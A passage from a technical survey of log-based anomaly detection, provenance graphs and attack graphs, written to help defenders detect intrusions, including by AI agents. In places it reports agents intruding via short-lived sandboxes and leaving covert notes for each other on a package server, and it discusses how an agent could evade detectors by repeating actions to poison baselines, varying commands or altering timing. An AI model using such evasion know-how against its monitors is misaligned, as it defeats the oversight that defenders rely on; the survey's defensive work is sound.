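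On BGL, flagging any event type absent from the training data gave an F1 of 0.993. BGL labels each log line separately, so a line is anomalous because of what it contains. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) notes that such labels miss any anomaly that consists of a sequence. It also found, using a transformer, that the occurrence and meaning of events mattered more than their order. Labels on whole sessions also mark the normal lines inside an anomalous session as anomalous, as *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) notes.

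How researchers split data into training and test sets can also make a sequence model look better than it is. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, re-evaluated DeepLog and four other neural detectors on four datasets. They found that shuffling log sequences before the split could produce unrealistically high accuracy, because the training data can then include events from after the test period. Shorter sequences, wrong labels and a low share of anomalies also changed the results, and they concluded that log-based detection remained unsolved. Their study did not isolate the effect of order, but it shows that an order-based model's high score is weak evidence that order caused it.

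Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more directly in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*. They trained classifiers on event counts, event order or the meaning of the words in each template, then varied how they split the data. The table shows average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Features and classifier | HDFS, random split | HDFS, unseen count patterns | BGL, random split | BGL, later period |
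|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, boosted trees | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Word meaning, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

In a random split of HDFS, 99.95% of test sessions had the same event counts as some training session, so almost any method could succeed. Every method did worse when that overlap was removed or when the test data came from a later period, and the LSTM, which models event order, never came first. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LSTM because it trained for at most five passes over the data with fixed settings, its results varied widely between runs, and it learned from labeled anomalies instead of predicting the next event as DeepLog does.

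*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports a similar result for detecting sessions in which an attacker had manipulated an organization's own agent. The main dataset had 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Metadata such as tool names and response lengths gave an AUROC of about 0.64. Adding the text of the tools' inputs and outputs raised this above 0.89. The best result, 0.975, came from decision trees that pooled the text of all the calls and ignored their order. A neural network with links between consecutive calls reached 0.917.

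These results probably overstate the performance of all the detectors. The attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a classifier might partly have learned to recognize that model's style. Zavrak guarded against another shortcut by testing on tasks absent from training. When a detector used only metadata, splitting the sessions at random instead raised AUROC by almost 26 percentage points.

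The best evidence for order comes from the old system-call data, which does contain attacks. In the decode trace, every run of five calls had occurred in normal use, and the attack could be detected only from the order of six calls. Even here, Tan and Maxion could not confirm that the attack had caused the new sequence, because a gap in the training data might also explain it.

A builder should therefore start with a detector that uses event counts and first occurrences, and add event order only if it improves results on later data. Order could matter more for intrusions than for faults, because an intruder can combine routine actions into a harmful chain, while a failing machine often logs a single error message that identifies the fault. HDFS and BGL contain no intrusions, so they can't be used to test this.

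### The unit, parallel activity and timing

The builder of a detector has to decide which events belong to the same sequence. A single process is the most predictable unit, because a mail or printing program does a limited number of things. But an intrusion may be spread across many short-lived processes, each with only a few ordinary events. And when an agent writes and runs a new program, there is no baseline for that program. The detectable event may then be in the parent process, such as a web server starting a shell for the first time.

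A session covers several processes, but an intruder can spread work across many sessions, as the agents at Hugging Face did with their short-lived sandboxes. Grouping events by account joins those sessions if they use the same account, but it also mixes the intruder's actions with the real owner's, and it splits the intruder's actions when they change accounts. Grouping events by machine keeps those actions together across accounts, but it includes everything else running on the machine and still splits the intruder's actions after lateral movement to another machine. Running detectors on two of these groupings at once helps if they fail in different cases, although each detector adds false alarms.

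Larger units also contain more parallel activity. If two programs each perform "open, read, close" and the log interleaves them as "open, open, read, read, close, close", every window of three events is new even though nothing unusual happened. Interleaving can also push two steps of an attack too far apart to share a window.

The easiest remedy is to separate events by process, task or session identifier before modeling them. Du and colleagues developed two methods for logs without such identifiers. One uses DeepLog's predictions to infer which events belong to the same task, and the other groups events that usually occur close together. Both assume that different tasks don't overlap in time, although one task may have several parallel threads. That may be true of a cloud service creating and deleting virtual machines, but it is rarely true of an employee's computer.

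The timing of events can reveal unusual behavior that their order does not. For example, a sequence of events without timestamps would not show the fixed interval of the control script at Hugging Face. DeepLog records the time since the previous log entry and uses a separate model to predict it along with other numerical values. A busy network or slow disk can change intervals, so a model trained on quiet weeks may raise false alarms during a backup. An agent's operator can also change them by slowing the agent down. It is therefore safer to let unusual timing add to an anomaly score than to require it for an alert.

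### Updating the baseline without absorbing an intrusion

Normal activity changes, so a detector with a fixed baseline will eventually flag routine work. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version. In the BGL data, Xiao and colleagues found that 1,222 of 2,746 templates first appeared in the last 30% of the log.

But any update can make the detector treat an intrusion as normal. If the test trace from the first example enters the baseline even once, "read, mmap, open" becomes a stored window and the same attack will produce no mismatches. A probabilistic model changes more gradually. An event that followed a certain history once in 1,000 cases still adds about 10 bits, but after 100 cases in 1,000 it adds only 3.3. An agent could make an action look normal just by repeating it thousands of times.

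The Hugging Face intrusion reached the company's systems on a Saturday, so a detector there that retrained every night on everything it recorded could have trained on the intrusion twice before Monday. Holding new data back for several weeks reduces this risk but causes more false alarms after each software change. Keeping dated copies of the baseline also helps, because defenders who discover an intrusion can return to a copy from before it began.

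Feedback from analysts carries a similar risk. When a user reports a false alarm, DeepLog adjusts its model to accept that event when it follows the same earlier events, which is useful if the user is right. But if OpenAI's responders had reported the June 27 port sweep as a false alarm to a detector like DeepLog, they would have trained it to accept an early sign of the intrusion. Each exception should be limited to one program, account and destination, and should expire.

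It is also hard to collect a first baseline that contains no attacks. Hofmeyr and colleagues knew that the printing attack needed 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, so they could check that it had not occurred. A defender looking for unknown attacks cannot check this way. Collecting the baseline in an isolated test environment keeps intruders out, but it also misses much of what real users do.

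### Raw commands or techniques

The vocabulary determines how much an improvised command can disrupt detection. A model of raw commands treats two differently worded commands as different events, even if they do the same thing. An agent that uses new wording for every command therefore produces a series of events absent from the model's training data.

If the model treats every unseen command as very unlikely, an intrusion gets a high score, but so does an administrator who types a new file name or installs a new tool. The detector measures novelty more than order, and an agent can avoid some of that novelty by using common commands. If the model replaces every unseen command with a single "unknown" symbol, as Xiao and colleagues did for their order model, it can no longer distinguish an unseen command that steals credentials from one that runs a harmless update. Their order model had the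 lowest average precision of the four in the later BGL period, when 55.5% of the anomalous test windows contained at least one new template.

Removing variable parts such as file names and addresses, as DeepLog does, keeps new values from making a familiar event look new. It can't help when the agent chooses a different tool. Representing the words of a command by their meaning can help there, because an unseen command may resemble a familiar one. This worked best on the later BGL data, but boosted trees on counts did better in the earliest period that Xiao and colleagues tested. Of the 1,222 new templates, 418 contained no word in the model's vocabulary. A language model trained on a wide range of text would cover more of the words, but that wouldn't be enough to identify which commands are normal on a particular server.

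System calls avoid part of this problem. The operating system in the 1998 study had only 182, and new code still has to use the calls the system provides. However, system calls are such small steps that copying a credential file and copying a report may produce the same sequence.

A technique-level model first labels each event with a type of action, such as account discovery, credential theft or remote login, so 20 differently worded commands to list accounts count as 20 instances of the same event. The model can then check whether an account has ever moved from account discovery to credential theft to a remote login. It can give a new sequence a high anomaly score even though every technique in it is familiar.

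The weak point is translating log records into attack steps. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to group network records into actions and match each action to ATT&CK. The records came from a two-day exercise in which security professionals attacked a simulated company network. The study compared the resulting tactics, the broader goals under which ATT&CK groups techniques, with labels derived from the attackers' own notes. Precision was high, but recall was lower and varied between attackers. Detection rates were above 90% for early stages visible on the network but fell sharply for later stages and for activity inside a machine. The network records contained little trace of those steps, so a better language model would probably not have recovered all of them, though host logs might have.

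Missing steps are especially damaging to a sequence model. If a translator has an independent 80% chance of recognizing each of five steps, it recovers the complete sequence only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). A scoring method should therefore allow gaps, for example by accepting any three of the five steps in the right order. Gaps are more likely when agents invent new implementations of a technique, because a translator built from known examples may not recognize the new implementations.

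Translating commands into techniques also removes details that distinguish an intruder from an administrator. Both may list accounts, read credentials and log in remotely, sometimes in that order, and the technique names don't show whether the administrator normally uses that server. A technique-level model should therefore keep the account, program, machine and destination with each event, and score how unusual the technique is for that combination. The raw command should also be stored, because analysts will need it and a command that hasn't been seen before can raise the score slightly. Techniques are still a better basis than raw commands for detecting an intruder that improvises, provided that the telemetry records the intruder's steps and the translator recognizes enough of them.

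## Detecting intrusions in provenance graphs

Related events must be grouped before a sequence model can evaluate their order. In a provenance graph, much of this grouping comes directly from the records, because each record identifies a process and the object it acted on.

### From audit records to a graph

Suppose an intruder gets a web server to save and run a small program. The audit log contains these seven records, made up for this example, among millions of others.

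| Time | Process | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | web worker 812 | receives from | address A |
| 02:14:08 | web worker 812 | writes | /tmp/upd |
| 02:31:40 | web worker 812 | starts | process 4471 |
| 02:31:40 | process 4471 | executes | /tmp/upd |
| 05:02:13 | process 4471 | reads | db.conf, which holds a database password |
| 05:02:15 | process 4471 | connects to | address B |
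| 05:02:16 | process 4471 | sends to | address B |

To build the graph, a program creates a node for each process, file and address when it first appears, and adds a timestamped edge for each record. This gives six nodes and seven edges. Each edge points in the direction that data or control moved, so that an analyst can trace causes. One path runs from address A through the worker, /tmp/upd and process 4471 to address B, and another runs from the password file through process 4471 to address B.

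An analyst who starts from the last record and follows the edges backward reaches the password file, the saved program, the web worker and address A. At each step, the analyst follows only earlier edges. If process 4471 had read another file at 05:10, that file could not have affected what the process sent at 05:02.

The process waited two and a half hours before it read the password. On a machine that logs 1,000 events a second, about 9 million records lie between the process's start and that read, so no practical window of consecutive events would contain both. In the graph, both events are edges on the same node. If a backup program reads the password file at 03:00, that read gets its own edge, but no path leads from the backup program to address B.

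### Dependency explosion

The example is simple because process 4471 did so little. A web worker may run for months. Suppose it receives 5,000 requests and then writes 200 files. The operating system's records usually don't show which request led to which file, so every file appears to depend on every request. That makes a million possible links, of which perhaps 200 are real. Because of this problem, called dependency explosion, tracing back from /tmp/upd leads to every other visitor as well as address A.

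In *Orthrus*, Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025) used records from attacks that DARPA, the US defense research agency, staged on test networks in 2018 and 2019. In the 2019 CADETS dataset, 401,065 nodes descended from the point where the attackers entered, but only 123 nodes, or about one in 3,300, had taken part in the attack.

Merging repeated edges makes the graph smaller but doesn't remove the false links. *Host Behavioral Consistency Modeling for Causal and Interpretable Intrusion Detection* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits how many dependencies each node can carry and keeps the most recent ones when a node reaches the limit. This stops the growth in dependencies, but on a busy process it may discard the link to an intruder who entered long ago. If a web server's log gives each request an identifier, it can help separate the activity of different requests.

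### From log to alert

Some detectors, such as HOLMES, match the graph against rules for known attack steps. Others learn from harmless activity and score departures from it. The survey *Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) follows the whole process from collecting logs to investigating an attack. A typical learning detector works as follows:

1. It reduces the log, for example by turning 500 reads of one file by one process into a single edge.
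2. It encodes nodes and edges as lists of numbers. Files in the same directory, or programs with similar command lines, should get similar numbers.
3. It learns from harmless activity. A common task is to predict the type of each interaction, such as "read" or "write", from the two nodes involved and their recent neighbors.
4. It scores each new edge by how wrong the prediction was. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true type, as in the sequence models.
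5. It groups high-scoring edges or nodes into an alert.

A weakness of the prediction task in step 3 is that the model predicts how two nodes will interact, but not whether they should interact at all. For example, when an unfamiliar program reads a password file, "read" is still the most likely interaction between a program and a file, so the score rises only if the unfamiliar pairing makes the model less certain.

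### Comparing whole runs

*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) avoids this task by comparing a machine's entire history with histories recorded while the machine was free of intruders. Each node starts with a label for its type. UNICORN then adds the labels of the incoming edges and the nodes they come from, in time order, and repeats this for a set number of hops. After one hop, the label of process 4471 means "a process that was started by another process, executed one file and read another". After more hops, the label also includes the fact that the executed file was written by a process that had received data from the network. UNICORN counts how often each label occurs.

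Going from one hop to three reduced UNICORN's false alarms from 96 to 2 in a test on 125 graphs of harmless activities, such as watching videos and reading email.

The number of different labels keeps growing, so UNICORN compresses the counts into a sketch, a list of 2,000 numbers that preserves the similarity between sets of counts. To measure this similarity, UNICORN converts the counts to shares, adds up the smaller share for each label, and divides by the sum of the larger shares. If three labels have shares of 50, 30 and 20% in one run and 40, 40 and 20% in another, the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. UNICORN gradually gives older counts less weight. But if process 4471 waits a month and then opens a connection, the new label still includes the process's earlier events if they are within the chosen number of hops.

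During training, UNICORN groups the sketches from each run into states, such as startup and steady operation, and records their order. During use, it checks whether each new sketch fits the current state or one that may follow it. The states and their order don't change after training, so an intruder can't gradually retrain UNICORN.

On three of DARPA's 2018 datasets, UNICORN detected every attack with a precision of at least 98%. It did worse on two attacks that Han and colleagues staged against a server that builds software, with 96% recall and 85% precision on the first and 80% recall and 75% precision on the second. They attribute part of the gap to DARPA's attackers having to search for weaknesses, while their own attackers already knew the target. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network should therefore be easier to detect than one that already knows the network well.

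UNICORN's main drawback is that an alert covers the whole graph. It can detect that a machine's behavior has changed, but an analyst then has to find a few relevant edges among millions.

### Scoring events and linking time windows

*KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) scores each event instead. Its detector summarizes each node's history in a list of 100 numbers, which it updates after every event. When an event adds an edge to the graph, the detector uses these histories and a sample of neighboring nodes to predict which of nine interaction types the edge is. The prediction error is the event's score.

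KAIROS then divides time into 15-minute windows and looks for suspicious nodes in each. A node is suspicious if one of its edges has an error at least 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average and the node was rare during normal operation. KAIROS measures rarity as ln(N / (Nᵥ + 1)), where N is the number of windows and Nᵥ is the number that contain the node. With 1,000 windows, a node that never appeared scores 6.9, and one that appeared in 900 scores 0.1.

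KAIROS puts windows that share a suspicious node in the same queue. The seven records in the example fall into windows starting at 02:00, 02:30 and 05:00. If the model scores their edges as unusual, /tmp/upd links the first window to the second, and process 4471 links the second to the third. The web worker is too common to link any windows, and excluding such common nodes limits dependency explosion.

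The score of a queue is the product of its windows' scores, and each window's score is the average of its high errors. Three linked windows with scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 60, while the last one alone would give 5. Multiplying also produces high scores for long queues of slightly odd windows. Ten windows with a score of only 1.6 give 110, so a harmless program that is slightly odd all day could outscore the intrusion. A builder should check the longest harmless queues before choosing a threshold.

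To explain an alert, KAIROS draws a summary graph of closely connected, high-scoring edges. In one of DARPA's 2018 attacks, recorded in the THEIA dataset, the attackers broke in through a web browser, installed programs that stayed inactive for several days, and then scanned the network. KAIROS reduced the 3.4 million edges in the flagged windows to 31. The summary closely matched DARPA's account but left out the browser's connections to two malicious addresses, because browsers routinely contact outside addresses.

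Across seven DARPA datasets, KAIROS flagged all 59 time windows that contained attack activity and 36 that did not, a precision of 62%. Cheng and colleagues reclassified 20 of the 36 as correct because they involved processes that the attackers had taken over earlier. In one case, a hijacked web server had gone back to serving ordinary requests. A responder would be right to distrust that server, but an analyst would find no attack activity in those windows.

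New software caused other false alarms. A screen-capture program absent from the training data triggered alerts on two days in 2019. After Cheng and colleagues retrained the model on the first day's false alarms, the second day's disappeared. As with DeepLog, this kind of retraining is safe only if the alarms were false.

### Naming the nodes involved

A responder needs to know which process to stop and which file to remove. Jiang and colleagues therefore designed ORTHRUS for "quality of attribution", which depends on how much work an analyst must do to interpret an alert, trace its cause and dismiss it if it is false.

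ORTHRUS scores edges by predicting their type, much as KAIROS does, but it reports individual nodes. Its threshold is the highest score in a set of harmless data kept out of training. It then splits the nodes above the threshold into two groups by score and reports only the higher group. If the threshold is 10 and four nodes score 10.2, 10.5, 18 and 21, it reports the last two. Finally, it traces the causes and effects of those nodes and adds the path most likely to be the attack.

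ORTHRUS is deliberately strict because one correctly flagged node can be enough to start an investigation. This strictness can make it miss malicious nodes. A single odd event in the harmless data can raise the threshold for everything else, and the split discards malicious nodes whose scores are only moderately high. According to *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, ORTHRUS found at least one malicious node in every attack across six DARPA datasets, with fewer false positives than the five systems it was compared with.

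### Why near-perfect scores did not mean usable detectors

Many earlier systems had reported near-perfect results on the same attacks. Much of the difference comes from what researchers counted as malicious. Jiang and colleagues compared DARPA's written accounts with the data by hand, then counted how many nodes would be labeled malicious under three common labeling rules.

| Dataset | All nodes | Within two hops of an attack node | In the same batch as an attack node | Descended from the entry point | Confirmed by hand |
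|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, 2018 | 268,153 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 | 68 |
| CADETS, 2019 | 3,111,378 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 | 123 |
| THEIA, 2019 | 747,452 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 | 69 |

Under the batch rule, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging 717,783 nodes in the 2019 CADETS data, even though more than 99.9% of them were harmless. KAIROS flagged all seven attack windows in that dataset, but when *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) tested it on individual nodes, it found none of the 123 malicious ones. This test puts KAIROS at a disadvantage because it was built to report windows and summary graphs, but the result shows that a detector can score perfectly on windows and still fail to identify the malicious nodes inside them.

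Generous labels can also inflate the measured performance of a system that scores individual nodes. ThreaTrace had a precision of 70% and a recall of 92% on the 2019 THEIA data while flagging more than 63,000 harmless nodes. Cheng and colleagues point out that its evaluation could count a flagged node as correct even if it was four hops away from the attack. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is even less informative, because a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate on this dataset.

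The datasets may also make detection too easy. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* cites research that found artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks in the DARPA datasets. *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing datasets use outdated techniques and cover short periods. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have begun testing provenance-based detectors in industrial settings.

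### Eight systems and a simpler one

Labels and data differ so much that published scores can't show which parts of a detector improve its performance. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems, including KAIROS, ORTHRUS and ThreaTrace, in one framework, later released as PIDSMaker. They could then give every system the same data, labels and tuning, and swap parts between systems. The experiments took 453 days of computation.

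They identified nine shortcomings. Alerts cover too much of the graph, and the usual measures don't show how many separate attacks a system found. Researchers set thresholds by hand, tune their own system more carefully than its competitors, and rarely report how much results vary between runs. Some also train their system's text encoder on the test data, which gives it information a defender wouldn't have. Better experiments or small changes can fix these six problems. The other three are more basic. The systems are needlessly complex, don't scale to many machines, and can't easily process events as they arrive.

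Bilot and colleagues compared systems without choosing a threshold by using attack detection precision, which measures how precise the alerts remain as a detector finds more of the attacks. It equals 1 if the detector ranks at least one node from each attack above all harmless nodes. Suppose a detector ranks a node from one of two attacks first, then 99 harmless nodes, then a node from the other attack. Precision is 100% when the detector has found the first attack but about 2% when it has found both, so the score is about 0.5.

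They also built a much simpler detector, Velox. It converts the file paths, command lines and addresses of two nodes into numbers, and a small neural network predicts how the nodes will interact without using their neighbors or history. Velox matched or beat the best earlier results on five of seven DARPA datasets. On the 2018 CADETS data, which contains three attacks, only Velox and ORTHRUS detected all three with high precision, and Velox needed far less time and memory.

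The study's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) explains that the comparison uses each system's best score, and that retraining the same system can give significantly different results. To pick the best of five runs, researchers rely on knowing where the attacks are, which a defender looking for an unknown intruder doesn't know.

Velox examines only one edge at a time, so its success suggests that most DARPA attacks stand out through unusual combinations of names. The log datasets had a similar problem, because simple counts did as well as models of order. The DARPA benchmarks therefore provide little evidence that learning the graph's structure improves detection, though the graph can still help an analyst trace the intruder's path after an alert. An intruder can choose the names of files and programs, but it is harder to change which resources are needed to reach a goal. Learned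 structure could therefore matter more against an agent than it does on the DARPA data, but this still needs testing on attacks without unusual combinations of names.

### Newer systems and automated investigation

ProvAgent, a system by Yan and colleagues, tests whether an entity's behavior fits its name. It learns from harmless activity how processes and files with a given name, and connections to a given port, usually behave. It represents each behavior as a point in space and, for each name or port, finds the smallest sphere around the average that contains 98% of the harmless examples. It raises an alert if a new point falls outside its sphere or lies closer to the average for a different name or port. For instance, it could report that a process named nginx, a web server, is behaving like find, a file-search tool. An analyst can understand such an alert quickly. Many of the false alarms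 come from simple commands such as mv and sleep, which make nearly the same system calls.

The table shows how many malicious and harmless nodes each system flagged in Yan and colleagues' tests.

| Dataset | Malicious nodes | ProvAgent, malicious / harmless | ORTHRUS, malicious / harmless | KAIROS, malicious / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEIA, 2018 | 118 | 71 / 6,574 | 8 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| CADETS, 2019 | 123 | 39 / 10,272 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
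| THEIA, 2019 | 69 | 20 / 3,131 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 |

ProvAgent found many more malicious nodes than ORTHRUS, but its precision was about 1% or lower. ORTHRUS gave an analyst a usable starting point in all three datasets, but it found nothing in a separate test on a single Windows machine. Which result is better depends on who or what will examine the alerts.

ProvAgent uses language models to investigate the nodes that a detector flags. One agent compares each flagged node with similar harmless ones, and another examines its neighbors. A third looks for missing steps in the attack, such as a login to another machine with no sign of stolen credentials, and has the others check for them. A fourth writes the report. Five attacks from 2018 had 49 known indicators in total, such as malicious files and addresses. The detector found 14 of them, and the investigation raised the total to 33 with DeepSeek-V3.2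 and 40 with GPT-5.2. Each day of logs took about 15 minutes on average and cost as little as $0.06.

These figures include the indicators the agents found, but not the false ones that remained in their reports. DARPA published accounts of these attacks years ago, so the models' training data may include them. When Yan and colleagues removed the agents' access to examples of harmless behavior, the agents kept confirming ordinary irregularities as attacks and the investigation never finished. ProvAgent treats each day's alerts as one intrusion, so it can combine two intruders' activity into one intrusion or split a week-long intrusion into several.

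Xu and colleagues filter alerts without a language model. They keep an alert only if a path links it to a network connection or an interactive shell, through which an intruder could have acted. On CADETS, their system's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.40 higher than that of the best earlier system. This measure ranges from −1 to 1 and accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. But on a busy web server, most processes have some path to a network connection, so the filter may remove few false alarms.

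### What an improvising agent changes

An agent might repeat the web server intrusion elsewhere with a different program, file name and address. Every value in the log would be different, but the graph would still run from network data through the web server to a new program that reads a password and connects out. If the agent passed commands to a shell instead of saving a program, the graph would lose the file node but keep the rest of the path.

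The path is less distinctive if the malicious code runs inside the web worker, because no new process appears and the worker may legitimately read the password to access the database. A detector that checks only the read would probably miss this. It does better if it also checks where the worker connects next, because the database is a normal destination and address B is not. An intruder could also try to imitate the normal structure, but Cheng and colleagues argue that this requires detailed knowledge of the target.

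Detection speed also matters. Cheng and colleagues justified their 15-minute windows partly by arguing that attackers move slowly, and in one DARPA attack nearly an hour passed between two steps. But an agent working at the rate recorded at Hugging Face on July 11 would take about 80 actions in a single window, and KAIROS needed up to four more minutes to process a window in that 2018 THEIA data. Five-minute windows reduced its performance only slightly, so a defender who expects agents should probably use them or score each event as it arrives.

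Yan and colleagues assume that an attacker has to use system resources and therefore leaves dependencies in the records. This is reasonable, but the graph contains only the resources that the defender monitors. In a short-lived sandbox, every process is new, so a model based on each node's history has little data to use. If the sandbox disappears before its records reach central storage, the evidence is lost. Sandboxes that repeat one fixed task can still share a good baseline, and UNICORN worked best on such uniform activity. Sandboxes that run code written by a model are much less predictable because their harmless activity is also new each time.

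Cloud services leave a different gap. If the intruder takes a cloud credential from the server and uses it from outside to copy stored data, the copying involves no monitored machine. The host graph ends where process 4471 reads the credential. The cloud log records the account and the data, and a builder can add both to the graph as nodes. But the host's record shows only that a process read a file, not which credential the file contained. To join the two logs, the defender needs an inventory of where each credential is stored.

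Movement to another machine is easier to represent, because both machines can record the same network connection. UNICORN and KAIROS accept records from several machines, and *Commander* (Liu, Bao and Hagenmeyer, 2025) presents a detector built specifically for attacks that cross machines. The recorded chain of events breaks at any machine that has no sensor or an inaccurate clock.

Shared services cause dependency explosion again, on a larger scale. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left notes for each other on a server that supplied software packages. A graph covering all the machines would connect those sandboxes through the server, but it would also connect them to every other machine that had fetched a package. To find which sandboxes had exchanged notes, a defender would need the server's own records of which account wrote each entry and which accounts later read it.

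## Using attack graphs to connect alerts into a path

When a provenance graph stops at a machine without a sensor, an attack graph can help fill in the missing steps, because it includes possible steps as well as recorded ones. If two alerts lie a few steps apart on a possible route, a defender can work out what probably happened between them.

### Preconditions and consequences

Each step in an attack graph has preconditions, which must hold before an intruder can take it, and consequences, which hold afterwards. A path is a chain of steps in which the consequences of earlier steps satisfy the preconditions of later ones.

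Consider a made-up network with a web server, a file server, an administrator's workstation and a database server. The internet can reach only the web server. The web server can reach the file server and the workstation, and both of these can reach the database server. A scan has found flaws in the web server and file server that let an outsider run code. The web server stores a password for the workstation, and the file server and workstation both store the database password. Three rules are enough to derive the graph:

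1. An intruder who controls a machine can take over any other machine it can reach that runs a flawed service.
2. An intruder who controls a machine can read the passwords stored on it.
3. An intruder who has a password for a machine, and controls another machine that can reach it, can log in.

Starting from a machine on the internet, these rules give seven steps.

| Step | Preconditions | Consequence |
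|---|---|---|
| A. Exploit the web server | A machine on the internet | Control of the web server |
| B. Exploit the file server | Control of the web server | Control of the file server |
| C. Read the database password on the file server | Control of the file server | Database password |
| D. Read the workstation password on the web server | Control of the web server | Workstation password |
| E. Log in to the workstation | Control of the web server and the workstation password | Control of the workstation |
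| F. Read the database password on the workstation | Control of the workstation | Database password |
| G. Log in to the database server | The database password, and control of the file server or workstation | Access to the data |

The intruder can reach the data through the file server (A, B, C, G) or through the workstation (A, D, E, F, G).

Sheyner and colleagues automated this kind of derivation in 2002. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) describes their method, which treats each combination of facts about the network and the intruder as a separate state. The method covers every possible attack in the model, but the number of states grows quickly. An example with two target machines had 101 reachable states. Adding two machines, four types of attack, and some flaws and firewall settings produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges,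 which took two hours to build.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoids most of this growth by deriving individual facts, such as "the intruder controls the file server", instead of states of the whole network. It assumes that an intruder never loses one privilege by gaining another, so it has to derive each fact only once. Once it had the scan results, MulVAL analyzed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds. On a real network with 700 users, it found that a flaw in an image library exposed users' files. Three other flaws on the same machines could wait because only people who could already log in could exploit them, and the administrators trusted those people. A detector has to relax the assumption about privileges because an intruder loses access when a responder changes a password.

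### Placing alerts on the graph

A program connects alerts by matching each one to a step in the graph and checking whether earlier alerts account for that step's preconditions. Suppose an alert at 02:00 reports an attack from the web server on the file server (B), and another at 05:00 reports an unusual database login from the file server (G). B gives the intruder control of the file server, which is one of G's preconditions.

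In *An Efficient and Unified Approach to Correlating, Hypothesizing, and Predicting Intrusion Alerts*, Wang, Liu and Jajodia (2005) match alerts to steps in the attack graph by alert type, source and destination. An alert about a Windows attack on a Linux machine matches no step, so their method ignores it. This removes a lot of noise, but agents make many failed attempts, so a defender may want to keep these alerts as separate evidence.

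The login also requires the database password, and no alert shows how the intruder got it. The method searches backward from G and adds a hypothetical alert for each missing step until it reaches real alerts or the intruder's starting position. It would add C, because the intruder could have read the password on the file server. It would also add the steps through the workstation, because the password could have come from there. These additions tell an analyst which records to check on both machines, but the hypothetical alerts are not evidence that those steps happened. When Wang and colleagues deleted one alert from a recorded attack, their method correctly restored it. This was a fairly easy test because the graph already contained the attack.

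Programs that compare each new alert only with recent ones miss the connection between steps that are far apart in time. Wang and colleagues' program instead keeps the latest alert for each step in the graph, however old it is. Its memory use therefore depends on the size of the graph, not on how long the intrusion lasts. In their test, it used less than 10% as much processor time and memory as Snort, which supplied the alerts. A drawback is that it can also match a false alert with alerts that arrive much later.

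*Correlating Intrusion Events and Building Attack Scenarios Through Attack Graph Distances*, by Noel, Robertson and Jajodia, scores how closely alerts are related by the distance between their steps in the attack graph. This method also tolerates missed alerts. But Wang and colleagues point out that a similar distance method cannot tell whether a step needs both of two earlier steps or only one of them.

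A graph can also change how much a single alert counts. Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, use the relationships between flaws to estimate the likelihood of attacks with several steps. When an alert arrives, a defender can update such an estimate with Bayes' rule:

P(compromised | alert) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the probability that the machine was compromised before the alert, r is the chance of the alert if the machine was compromised, and f is the chance if it wasn't. Suppose r is 80% and f is 5% for an alert on the file server. If p is 1%, the alert raises the probability of compromise to 14%. If the web server is known to be compromised, so that p is 30%, the same alert raises the probability to 87%. This assumes that a compromised web server doesn't change r or f, and that the two machines' alerts have no shared harmless cause,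 such as a software update that triggers both.

### Linking stages without a list of flaws

These methods depend on a scan of the network. Tedesco and Aickelin (2010) contrast them with methods that need no scan because they use a general model of how types of attack relate to each other. HOLMES, the rule-based detector mentioned earlier, takes a similar approach. Its 16 rules assign events in a provenance graph to seven stages: initial compromise, foothold, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance, lateral movement, completing the mission and cleanup (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018).

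Most of the rules have preconditions. For example, starting a shell counts as gaining a foothold only if a chain of events connects it to an earlier sign of initial compromise. HOLMES doesn't require information about which flaw the intruder used to get in.

HOLMES also limits dependency explosion by estimating how many programs an intruder would have to exploit to control the connection between two steps. Suppose a hijacked web server writes to a log, and an administrator independently starts a program that reads it. The intruder would have to exploit that program as well to control it, so the connection has a value of 2. If the web server had started the program, the value would be 1. In the tests, HOLMES ignored connections with values above 3.

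HOLMES then multiplies the severities of the stages it has connected:

Score = s₁^1.1 × s₂^1.2 × … × s₇^1.7

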